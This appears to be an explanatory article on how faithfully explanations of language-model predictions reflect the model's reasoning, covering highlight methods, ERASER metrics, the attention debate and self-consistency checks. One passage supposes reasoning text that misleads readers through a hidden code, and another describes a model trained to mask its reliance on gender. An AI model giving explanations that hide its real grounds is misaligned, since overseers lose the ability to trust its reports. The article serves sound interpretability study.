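# How faithful are a model's explanations? Explanation types compared by how closely they track the prediction

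## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful, and why is it a matter of degree?

A language model turns an input, such as a question or a film review, into a prediction through billions of arithmetic steps that no person can follow directly. People who act on the prediction, such as a doctor checking a diagnosis or an engineer looking for an error, often want to know why the model made it, and researchers have developed many kinds of explanation for them. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct or whether readers find the explanation satisfying.

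An invented example shows how much explanations differ in form. A model reads the review "The acting is excellent, though the film is slow" and labels it positive with probability 0.90. Six types of explanation for that label might look like this:

| Type | Explanation of the label "positive" |
|---|---|
| Highlight | Scores for the words: "excellent" +0.6, "slow" −0.2, the rest near zero |
| Edited input | With "dreadful" in place of "excellent", the label becomes negative |
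| Free-text reason | "The reviewer admires the acting, and that outweighs the complaint about pace." |
| Chain of thought | Before the label, the model writes: "Strong praise, mild complaint. The praise wins, so the label is positive." |
| Built-in structure | The model writes a short program that subtracts complaint from praise, and an interpreter runs it to get the label |
| Internal description | A few components in the middle layers respond to "excellent" and push the output towards "positive"; others carry a weaker signal from "slow" |

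When the model writes the reason or reasoning itself, the result is a self-explanation. Highlight scores are more often post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the prediction.

Each row could be true of some model. Suppose the training reviews came from a website where happy customers tended to write "film" and unhappy ones "movie", and the model learned this pattern and based its prediction mostly on the word "film". The highlight and the free-text reason would both be misleading, even though they would still read well.

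### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which papers on natural language processing (NLP) had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is accurate.

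Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of unfaithful explanations with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may give weight to grounds that played no part in the prediction, without any reason to suspect a problem. They think this may be the worst case, since an implausible explanation would at least put the judge on guard.

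Attention weights are the internal numbers that set how much a model draws on each word, and many people had read them as explanations. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, describes an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while still relying on gender. Anyone who checked only the weights would have judged the model unbiased.

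An explanation can have one of the two properties and completely lack the other. Lyu and colleagues point out that a copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation but would mean nothing to any reader. Conversely, one could ask readers which words they would rely on and present their answer as the explanation. They would find it entirely convincing, but it would have nothing to do with the model.

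An explanation that looks odd may still be faithful. If the highlight for the film review put most of its weight on "the" and "is", the model may really rely on those words because of a quirk in its training data, or the highlighting method may have misrepresented the model, and we can't tell which by examining the highlight alone.

For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg think tests of faithfulness should leave out human judgement of explanations. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject judging explanations against the correct answers to the task, because a faithful method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes. They distrust users' performance with the explanations as a measure too. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is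 right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would trust the nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model decided.

Self-explanations make plausibility and faithfulness easier to confuse, because fluent prose seems candid. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong. Strictly, this is evidence about plausibility, since a faithful account of a mistake can also be persuasive. But it suggests that a reader's confidence is a poor guide to whether the explanation is faithful.

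### Which comes first, the answer or the explanation?

A model can produce a label and an explanation in different orders. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a formula for each order, in which x is the input, ŷ is the predicted label and z is the explanation. The sign ∼ means that the model draws what is on the left from the probability distribution on the right.

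- Predict-then-explain: ŷ ∼ p(ŷ | x), then z ∼ p(z | x, ŷ). The model settles on "positive" and afterwards writes a reason for it.
- Explain-then-predict: z ∼ p(z | x), then ŷ ∼ p(ŷ | x, z). The model writes the reason, then uses both the review and the reason to choose a label.
- Joint: (z, ŷ) ∼ p(z, ŷ | x). One model produces the label and the reason together.

Authors disagree about what counts as explain-then-predict. Lyu and colleagues reserve the name for systems whose predictor receives only the explanation, so that the last step is ŷ ∼ p(ŷ | z). In the running example, the predictor would receive "strong praise, mild complaint" but not the review. A predictor that also receives the review can ignore the explanation and decide from the review alone, so Lyu and colleagues class such systems, including chain of thought, as joint. Sun writes chain of thought as r ∼ p(r | x), then ŷ ∼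 p(ŷ | x, r), where r is the reasoning text. This has the same form as Sun's explain-then-predict, and Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, count chain of thought as explain-then-predict.

The joint formula doesn't specify whether z or ŷ comes first, because the chain rule of probability lets us write p(z, ŷ | x) as either p(z | x) × p(ŷ | x, z) or p(ŷ | x) × p(z | x, ŷ). The order in which the model writes them shows which one could have influenced the other.

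The order in which a model produces its prediction and explanation limits what kind of faithfulness the explanation can have. Siegel and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness, which means that the explanation names the factors that drove the prediction, from causal faithfulness, which means that the prediction depends on the explanation's text. Text written after an answer cannot have influenced it, so predict-then-explain rules out causal faithfulness. Explain-then-predict allows it, as does a joint output in which the explanation comes first, but neither guarantees it. If the predictor still has access to the input, only a test can show whether it used the explanation.

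An explanation can be faithful in the explanatory sense even if it is produced after the prediction. A reason the model writes after the label may correctly identify "excellent" as the word that mattered, and so may a highlight that an outside method computes a week later.

Siegel and colleagues give reasons to measure separately whether an answer depends on an explanation and whether the explanation is informative about the answer. A model may not need written reasoning for a given task, and the more capable it becomes, the more tasks it may be able to solve without any. Its reasoning text could then name the right factors even though the model would have given the same answer without it. An answer could also depend on reasoning that misleads the reader, because a model might use words differently from people, through gradual drift in training or because something in training rewarded a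 hidden code. Suppose the length of the model's reasoning about the acting decided the label. Deleting the reasoning would change the answer, so the test for causal dependence would come out positive, but a person who read the text would learn the wrong reason for the answer.

### The assumptions behind the tests

Nobody can directly compare a model's "reasoning process" with an explanation of it, so testers need some assumption about how reasoning shows up in things they can observe. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions behind the tests in use by 2020. They stated these assumptions so that others could debate them, and other researchers have since done so.

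The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter obtained such pairs in 2019 by training a second model to mimic the first while yielding different explanations. The assumption also supports a more direct test for explanations that can make predictions themselves, such as a small decision tree that stands in for a large model. The tree should give the same answers as the large model, and its fidelity is the share of answers on which they agree. When an explanation can't be run as a program, people can read the input and the explanation and try to reproduce the model's decision.

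Lyu and colleagues reject the comparison of two models as a test of faithfulness, and they give a strong counterexample. Sorting algorithms all return the same sorted list, but one may repeatedly swap neighbouring items while another splits the list and merges the halves. A method that explained these two programs differently would be correct. Herrewijnen and colleagues add a difficulty specific to language models. The same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs, so a tester learns little from a single run.

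According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. In the corresponding robustness test, we change the input slightly, confirm that the decision stays the same, and check whether the explanation does too. If "the film is slow" becomes "the film is a bit slow" and the label is still positive at about 0.90, the highlight should not move from "excellent" to "acting".

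Explanations for similar inputs may also differ because the model really used different grounds for each. Lyu and colleagues imagine two photographs of a cat that differ only in the length of the fur. A model could recognise one by the body and the other by the ears, with equal confidence. Robustness is harder to judge for text because it is unclear what counts as a small change in wording, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a language model's output. Lyu and colleagues do not recommend robustness as a measure of faithfulness, though they think stable explanations are easier for people to understand.

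Finally, the linearity assumption holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Erasure tests rely on this assumption. A tester deletes the words that the explanation ranks highest and expects the decision to change, or deletes the lowest-ranked words and expects it to stay the same. The widely used comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are versions of this test. In the running example, deleting "excellent" should weaken support for the label more than deleting "slow".

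Words don't contribute independently, however. Lyu and colleagues borrow the example "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad." If either "mediocre" or "bad" is removed, the other still makes the review negative, so anyone who deletes one word at a time will conclude that neither matters. Language models can also fall back on what they learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that some still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been removed from the input. The highlighted words may never have been the real basis of the prediction, or the model may have switched to a different basis once they were missing.

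Each of these tests assumes something about models that is false for at least some of them, so a faithful explanation can fail. Passing is also weak evidence, because most of the tests check for a property that a faithful explanation should have but an unfaithful one may have by chance. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend running more than one test.

### Why every explanation fails somewhere

By 2020, it was common for one researcher to propose an explanation method and another to construct a case where it failed, then conclude that the method was not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue indefinitely, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and an approximation loses information. The pigeonhole principle (with more pigeons than holes, some hole gets at least two) then implies that the explanation will differ from the reasoning on some inputs.

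The film review has nine words, so there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to highlight some, all or none of them. A large network can process those words in vastly more than 512 ways, so different processes must share a highlight, which cannot describe all of them exactly. Scores carry more information than highlights, and sentences carry more still, but any explanation short enough to read has the same problem. A copy of all the weights loses nothing, but nobody can use it. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a tension between faithfulness and compactness.

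Under a strict standard, faithful or not, every usable explanation would therefore fail, and we would have no basis for preferring one to another. Jacovi and Goldberg asked instead for a graded standard, under which a method could be sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice. They suggested assessing the degree of faithfulness by model and task, and by region of input, which may be a neighbourhood of similar inputs or even a single one. For example, a method might be unfaithful for some question-answering task but faithful enough for film reviews. A highlighting method could also do well on short reviews with one strong adjective and badly on sarcastic ones, and a user who knew this could trust it on the first kind.

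Average scores can hide variation in how faithful individual explanations are. Subhash and colleagues treat this as a separate property, homogeneity, and note that it becomes a question of fairness when explanations are more accurate for some groups of people than for others. A bank's explanations might be faithful on average and still give one group of applicants reasons that had little to do with their refusals.

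How faithful an explanation needs to be also depends on its use. Subhash and colleagues argue that when a patient wants to know what to change to lower their risk of heart disease, naming a factor that doesn't affect the prediction is a serious error. An explanation with the same flaw could be good enough for a scientist searching a model's predictions about proteins, who can discard a few false leads and would rather not miss a true one.

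Jacovi and Goldberg challenged the field to define the grades formally, and researchers have responded with many definitions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this was to be expected because faithfulness is a shared requirement that its usual definition only partly specifies. They argue that different measures therefore fill the gaps differently and can even rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For the film review, one gap is whether leaving out "slow" counts against a highlight that marks only "excellent". It does if the highlight is supposed to list everything that mattered, but not if it is supposed to give the main reason.

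### Why there is no ranking of families

With grades one might hope for a league table. Lyu and colleagues decline to provide one. They sort methods into five families by how the methods work:

- Similarity-based methods point to training examples that the model represents in a similar way, such as another review that praised the cast.
- Analysis of model-internal structures looks at activations and attention weights.
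- Backpropagation-based methods compute how strongly the output would react to a slight change in each word.
- Counterfactual intervention changes a word or an internal state and watches the result.
- Self-explanatory models supply the explanation as part of making the prediction.

Explanations of the same type, among the six in the example, can belong to different families. A highlight may come from attention weights, backpropagation or deleting words, and its faithfulness depends on which method produced it.

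Lyu and colleagues decline to rank the families of explanation methods by faithfulness, mainly because the methods within a family vary so much that a verdict on the whole family would be, in their words, "impractical and unjust". Self-explanatory models are the clearest case, since some produce a program that an interpreter executes to get the answer, while others write a reason after the answer is fixed. Researchers also have no agreed standard for ranking, and results from different tests are often not comparable. Lyu and colleagues instead describe which families aim at faithfulness by design and where each has had problems. For instance, researchers have rarely tested similarity-based methods for faithfulness, and have tested counterfactual methods more often than the others.

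The refusal seems right for families of explanations, but we can still compare particular explanations on particular tests if we are clear about what each test can show.

### Three questions to ask of any explanation

An explanation is causally faithful if the answer depends on it. For a chain of thought, one can test this by cutting the words "strong praise" from the reasoning, letting the model continue from the altered text, and checking whether the 0.90 changes. The test makes sense only when the explanation exists before the answer. Highlights and after-the-fact reasons are produced after the answer, so the answer can't depend on them.

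Does the explanation predict what the model does on changed inputs? This can be asked of every type. If the praise for the acting really outweighed the complaint about pace, then replacing "excellent" with "adequate" should pull the probability down. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build their whole measure on this idea. An observer, itself a language model, predicts how another model will answer a related question, first without that model's explanation and then with it. Their score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible:

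(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An observer whose accuracy rises from 70% to 79% has gained 9 of the 30 missing points, which gives a score of 0.30. A score of 1 means the explanation allowed perfect prediction, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the observer. Across 18 recent models, Mayne and colleagues found scores between 0.11 and 0.37 for self-explanations of yes-or-no judgements on topics such as health and income. Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for this kind of graded result.

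*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes an explanation that produces the same outputs as the model from one whose steps match the model's internal mechanisms. It calls the latter "explanatory faithfulness", a phrase Siegel and colleagues use differently. For example, a description of one of the sorting programs would predict every output of the other but get every step wrong.

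Some researchers conclude that a test that never looks inside the model cannot measure faithfulness, only whether the model's outputs are consistent with one another. Siegel and colleagues disagree. They argue that if changing part of the input shifts the model's output, the tester has learned that the model's reasoning depends on that part in that context. This seems correct but incomplete. If replacing "excellent" with "adequate" lowers the label's probability, we know that the label depended on the word, but not yet whether the model weighed the acting against the pace, as it wrote in its explanation, or just added up the positive words.

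## Do highlighted words show what the model relied on?

The highlight in the running example gave each word a score. A procedure outside the model computes such scores, and different procedures can produce different scores for the same prediction. (We can also ask a model which words decided its prediction, but that is a self-explanation and can go wrong in other ways.) Four procedures are common, and each rests on a different assumption about what it means for a word to matter.

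### How the scores are computed

The simplest procedure deletes a word, runs the model again and records how far the probability falls. Without "excellent", the film review gets 0.35 instead of 0.90, so the word scores 0.55. Researchers often replace the word with a padding or mask token instead (a token is a word or piece of a word). Deletion works only if removing an important word on its own changes the probability. It fails for "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad", where "mediocre" and "bad" both score zero.

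Gradient methods measure each word's influence without deleting it. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient is the rate at which the output would change if we nudged those numbers slightly. Gradients take little compute, but they can miss a word whose effect has levelled off. Suppose we gradually turn up "excellent" from 0 (absent) to 1 (its full strength in the real review). The probability climbs from 0.35 to 0.90 by the time we reach 0.6, then stays flat. The gradient at 1 is therefore zero, although the word raised the probability by 0.55.

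Integrated gradients deals with this by measuring the gradient at many points on the way from a blank baseline to the real input:

score of word i = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(E′ + (k/m)(E − E′)), for k = 1, …, m

Here f is the model's output, E holds the embeddings of the whole review, and E′ holds those of the baseline (often a row of padding tokens). For word i, eᵢ and e′ᵢ are the entries in E and E′, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to that word's embedding; m is the number of steps. With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between the output on the review and the output on the baseline. The method assumes that the baseline represents an absence of information, and that the points between the baseline and the review, which correspond to no actual words, are informative about how the model treats real text.

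LIME (short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple stand-in for the model around one input. It makes many copies of the review with random words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results:

probability ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

Each z is 1 if that word is present and 0 if it is missing, and copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weights w are the scores. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works without access to the internals. It assumes that, near this one review, the model behaves roughly like a sum of separate word effects. If that assumption is wrong, LIME still returns scores, but they describe the stand-in better than the model.

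Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. A word's score is its average contribution over all the sets of other words that might be present:

score of word i = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

S runs over the sets of words that leave out i, and n is the number of words. Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 if the text contains "mediocre", "bad" or both, and 0.50 if it contains neither. If only these two words can be removed, "mediocre" adds 0.45 when "bad" is absent and nothing when "bad" is present, which averages to 0.225. "Bad" gets the same score, and the two add up to the full 0.45 that deletion missed. Each additional word doubles the number of subsets, so software estimates the values from a sample. Most of the subsets are also fragments that nobody would write, and the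 method assumes that the model's output on them is relevant to its prediction for the full sentence.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

With several methods giving different highlights, researchers needed a way to compare them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and proposed two measures of faithfulness that don't use those marks. If r is the set of highlighted words, x the input and ŷ the predicted label, then:

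comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without r)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed. Higher is better, because a large drop suggests that the highlight includes words the prediction needed. Removing "excellent" lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. Sufficiency measures how much confidence drops when the model sees only the highlighted words. Lower is better, because a small drop suggests that those words are enough by themselves. If confidence is 0.85 when the model sees only "excellent", sufficiency is 0.05. Either measure is negative if the model becomes more confident after losing words.

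A highlight can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the "mediocre, maybe even bad" review, "mediocre" alone may be entirely sufficient, yet its comprehensiveness is zero because removing it leaves "bad". Shanklin and colleagues showed that rankings from different measures, including these two, can conflict.

When a method gives scores instead of a fixed selection, someone has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues also offered a version that avoids a single cut-off. It removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averages the drops to give the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). These are their results for film reviews, with a random ranking for comparison. The last column shows how well the ranking matches the words that people marked.

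| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

All three methods beat random ranking here, so the highlights carry information about the model. But on e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, random words preserved the prediction better than the words highlighted by attention, with a sufficiency of 0.487 against 0.583 (lower is better).

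LIME had the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency on six of the seven datasets. Part of that lead may come from how the measures work, because they test scores by removing words, which is also how LIME learns its scores. A method that predicts the effects of removing words well should do well on these measures, even if removing words is a poor way to find out what the model relied on.

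### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights were the most popular highlights of the late 2010s because many models already computed them. When a model put most of its weight on "waste" in a bad review, that word seemed to explain the prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested two consequences of this interpretation: attention should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions.

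"Attention is not Explanation" mainly tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and blend each word's representation with those of its neighbours. The average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 on a large set of film reviews, on a scale where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means identical rankings. It was about 0.1 for sorting newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball. The blending seems to be part of the reason for these low correlations, because the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately.

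In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 both times. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one would be misleading.

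Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the argument from substitute weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace instead picked new weights separately for each review, without using those parameters, so they had not shown that any actual model would attend to "was". The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights produce the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that attention could be one of several possible explanations of a prediction.

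They then tested whether the models needed attention at all. Giving every word equal weight barely lowered performance on the two news tasks. On one of them, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. We can therefore learn little about attention from these tasks either way, or as they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Equal weights made more difference when predicting diabetes from hospital records, where the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

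Wiegreffe and Pinter's most informative experiment put attention weights from the original recurrent model into a plain network that looked at each word in isolation. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this network too. On the diabetes task, the plain network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the original model's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran the same test with weights from rival models they had trained to mimic the original. These weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, and they helped the plain network less than the original's did, scoring 0.503 on diabetes. On a task about types of anaemia, however, the rival's weights did as well as the original's, so the argument against rival weights doesn't hold for every task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic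 Perspective* (2022) later reported that the same kind of training failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks, which suggests that rival weights are easiest to find in simple classification.

The two papers settled less than their titles suggest. Both sides accept that attention in recurrent networks often disagrees with gradients and deletion. An alternative set of weights is weak evidence against attention unless a trained model could have produced it. But weights that are useful to another network aren't necessarily faithful, because they can pick out words that are informative about the topic without showing how much the original model used each one. The ERASER results are consistent with Jain and Wallace's worry. Attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven datasets but agreed best with people's marks on five, so someone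 who judged highlights by how sensible they look would often have chosen the least faithful ones.

### What deletion does to the input

Deleting "excellent" leaves "The acting is, though the film is slow", and testing sufficiency leaves only "excellent". Both inputs are probably out-of-distribution, meaning the model saw little text like them in training. Its probability may fall to 0.35 because the deleted word mattered, because the remaining sentence is ungrammatical, or both, and comprehensiveness can't distinguish these causes. The problem affects both methods that score words by deleting them and tests that delete words.

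Comparing a highlight with random words partly solves this problem, since deleting random words also produces odd text. But removing a verb may damage the grammar much more than removing "the", so a method could score well by picking words whose removal changes the prediction only because it makes the text ungrammatical.

A more thorough fix is to retrain the model on texts with the highlighted parts removed, so that such texts no longer look strange to it. Hooker and colleagues published this idea in 2019 as ROAR. DeYoung and colleagues note that their AOPC scores are similar in concept but reuse the existing model. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it changes what we are testing. The new model may learn to judge reviews by "slow" once "excellent" is gone, and then its accuracy reflects the information left in the text, not the words that the first model used.

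Softer perturbation leaves every word in place but weakens it. The tester sets randomly chosen numbers in each word's embedding to zero, and the word's score determines how many. If "excellent" scores 0.6, the tester measures comprehensiveness by zeroing about 60% of its embedding and leaving words scored near zero almost intact. To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps about 60% of "excellent" and almost none of those other words. The test therefore uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. A half-erased embedding still doesn't correspond to any real word, so this only reduces the problem.

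Normalised AOPC tackles a related difficulty, which is that some models react more strongly than others to any deletion at all. For each input, it finds the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking of the words could achieve and rescales the result:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose one model's comprehensiveness can range from 0.05 to 0.60 and a highlight scores 0.30. Another model's can range only from 0.02 to 0.20, and a highlight scores 0.18. The first highlight has the higher raw score, but the normalised scores are 0.45 and 0.89, so the second comes much closer to the best ranking available for its model. Nine words can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so for longer texts the tester has to approximate the extremes. Normalising makes scores from different models easier to compare, but the text left after deletion is as unnatural as before.

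### Words that work together

Even a perfect score for each word would not show how the words combine to produce the prediction. In the earlier model, "mediocre" and "bad" were interchangeable. In a second model, each adds separately to the probability of "negative", which is 0.50 with neither word, 0.725 with one and 0.95 with both. Shapley values are averages, and the correct value for each word is 0.225 in both models. But deleting "bad" from a text that contains both words would leave the first model's prediction unchanged and lower the second's by 0.225.

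This matters most when a task requires comparing two texts. In a fact-checking example from Sun, the top words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". This list doesn't show that the match between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence supported the verdict. One remedy is to score pairs of tokens, one from each text. A version of Shapley values does this by averaging a word's contribution only over sets that contain the other word. The score for "mediocre" given "bad" is zero in the interchangeable model and positive in the additive one, a difference that single-word scores missed.

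Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations based on single tokens, token pairs and pairs of longer spans. To find spans, they linked tokens by their pair scores and used an algorithm that looks for tightly linked groups. Neighbouring tokens in a group formed a span, and each span pair's score was an average over its token pairs. They computed all three types from Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, using two small models, BERT and BART, on SNLI (inference between sentences) and FEVER (fact-checking), which gave 12 comparisons.

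A pair of spans covers more text than a single token, so Sun and colleagues gave each explanation type the same number of distinct tokens to make the deletion test fair. They counted how often the predicted label changed, which is a coarser measure than ERASER's, which tracks how far the label's probability fell.

Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in 7 of the 12 comparisons, token pairs in the other 5, and spans in none. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the extra words that make a span readable but do little for the prediction. Because the number of tokens is fixed, words like "of the" in a span take the place of others that might have mattered. They also report that spans were the most sufficient in 7 of the 12, but this result is less certain because their formula counts the labels that stay the same, which makes higher scores better, while they describe lower scores as better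 in the captions of their detailed plots.

Agreement with human annotators showed the opposite pattern. For BERT on FEVER, single-token highlights scored between 57% and 61%, below the 63% for random tokens, while spans scored between 67% and 72%. On SNLI, spans and single tokens were mostly within a few points of random, perhaps because annotators had marked much of each short sentence pair. The gap was clearer when Sun and colleagues compared whole pairs of spans with the pairs that people had marked. On SNLI, span pairs from BERT's attention scored 57%, against 34% for random pairs. Shapley values scored 30%, although they had done well on comprehensiveness.

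Sun and colleagues call this a trade-off and hope for methods that do well on both. Some of the trade-off may be unavoidable, because when a model relies on odd words, a method could raise the agreement only by hiding those words.

They also trained a second model to predict the first model's labels, with and without highlights marked in the text. Spans helped most in 9 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 7.9 F1 points. This shows that spans carry usable information about the predictions, but the second model saw the highlights for the same input whose label it had to predict, which is easier than predicting what the first model would do on a changed input.

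### Can a highlight show where an answer came from?

None of the tests so far has a known right answer. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses a setting where part of the right answer is known. Many applications give a language model a passage to consult, and the model can answer either from the passage or from what it learned in training. Asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, a model answers "Newport" from memory. The researchers then supplied a passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good highlight should mark words in the passage.

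They built four situations from this idea: one conflicting passage, one irrelevant passage containing a different city, two conflicting passages, and one conflicting passage with one irrelevant passage. They tested five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. The highlights came from deletion, integrated gradients, attention in the last layer, and a new method called MechLight. A model has many attention heads, components that each draw information from the text in their own way. MechLight looks for the head that most strongly pushes the output towards the answer given and away from the competing answer, then shows which text that head attended to.

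Even the best methods left most of the uncertainty about which source the model had used. When the model was given one passage that conflicted with its memory, the five highest scores from deletion typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty over whether it had used the passage or its memory. The five highest from MechLight removed about 17%, and those from integrated gradients and attention removed about 9%. With two passages, MechLight removed about 25% of the uncertainty over which one the model had used, and deletion removed about 18%.

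Sun and colleagues conclude that MechLight is the best method overall, but the comparison favours it because MechLight, unlike the other methods, selects a head using information about which source the answer came from. When the answer came from the passage, it takes the head that most promotes the passage's answer. When the answer came from memory, it takes the head that most promotes the remembered answer. Its highlights can therefore differ between the two cases partly because the selection rule differs.

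The methods did somewhat better at finding the exact answer word. The score is 1 divided by the answer's rank in each highlight, averaged over the examples, so 1 means always first and 0.33 corresponds to about third place. With one conflicting passage, the median was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for deletion, while attention averaged 0.147. So integrated gradients can often find "Ankara" in the passage but give little sign of whether the model used the passage.

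The methods did worse on longer passages. The shortest passages averaged 38 tokens and the longest about 700, and on the long ones no method reliably ranked the passage the model had used above the other. Deletion and integrated gradients tended to rank the later passage higher, while the two attention-based methods tended to rank the earlier one higher. Swapping the passages didn't remove this bias, so their content can't explain it. Because the methods have opposite biases on the same models, at least some of the bias must come from the methods themselves.

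Sun and colleagues also read 200 cases in which the model had copied its answer from the passage but the answer was missing from the top five tokens. Some highlights fell on full stops and words like "the", some on names close to the answer, and others on the question. Highlights on the question may still be faithful, because the model could not have selected what to copy without it, but they don't show a reader where the answer came from.

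The researchers also measured comprehensiveness, a deletion test, on some of the same highlights, so its scores can be compared with the known source of the answer. For single conflicting passages, attention had the highest comprehensiveness of the four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and the lowest on Pythia-6.9B, on both datasets they checked. A developer using comprehensiveness to pick a method for the Qwen model would have chosen attention, even though it gave almost no indication of where the answer came from across the study as a whole.

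## When a model names the decisive words or edits the input, does its claim hold up?

When a model itself names the words that decided its label, we can check the claim by running the model again, provided we request it in the right form. Three forms allow this. For the film review, they might look as follows:

- Word list: "excellent"
- Redaction: "The acting is [REDACTED], though the film is slow"
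- Edit: "The acting is dreadful, though the film is slow"

The word list and the redaction both imply that the model could not label the review without the word "excellent". The edit, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation, implies that the model would label the edited review negative.

### The self-consistency check

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested these implications with what they call a self-consistency check. For an edit, it has four steps:

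1. Ask the model for the sentiment of the review. It answers "positive".
2. Ask it to make the review negative with as few changes as possible.
3. Open a new session, which contains nothing from the first two steps, and ask for the sentiment of the edited review.
4. The edit passes if the model now answers "negative".

If the explanation is a word list, the tester replaces the listed words with "[REDACTED]" before step 3. In a redaction, the model has already done this. Either type of explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the review, so the question has to offer "unknown" as an answer. This check resembles comprehensiveness, except that each explanation passes or fails. It therefore works on models that give no probabilities, and the share of explanations that pass measures how faithful the model's explanations are overall.

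The new session matters because a model that still has the request for a negative review in its context may answer "negative" for that reason alone. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven open models to edit inputs from six datasets, then checked the edits both in a new session and with the earlier conversation in context. One task was to rewrite a school maths problem so that its answer became a particular number. None of the edits by a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters passed in a new session, but 86% passed with the conversation in context. In other cases the conversation lowered the pass rate, as with a small Llama model whose rate fell from 33% to 9% on decisions such as whether to grant someone a loan.

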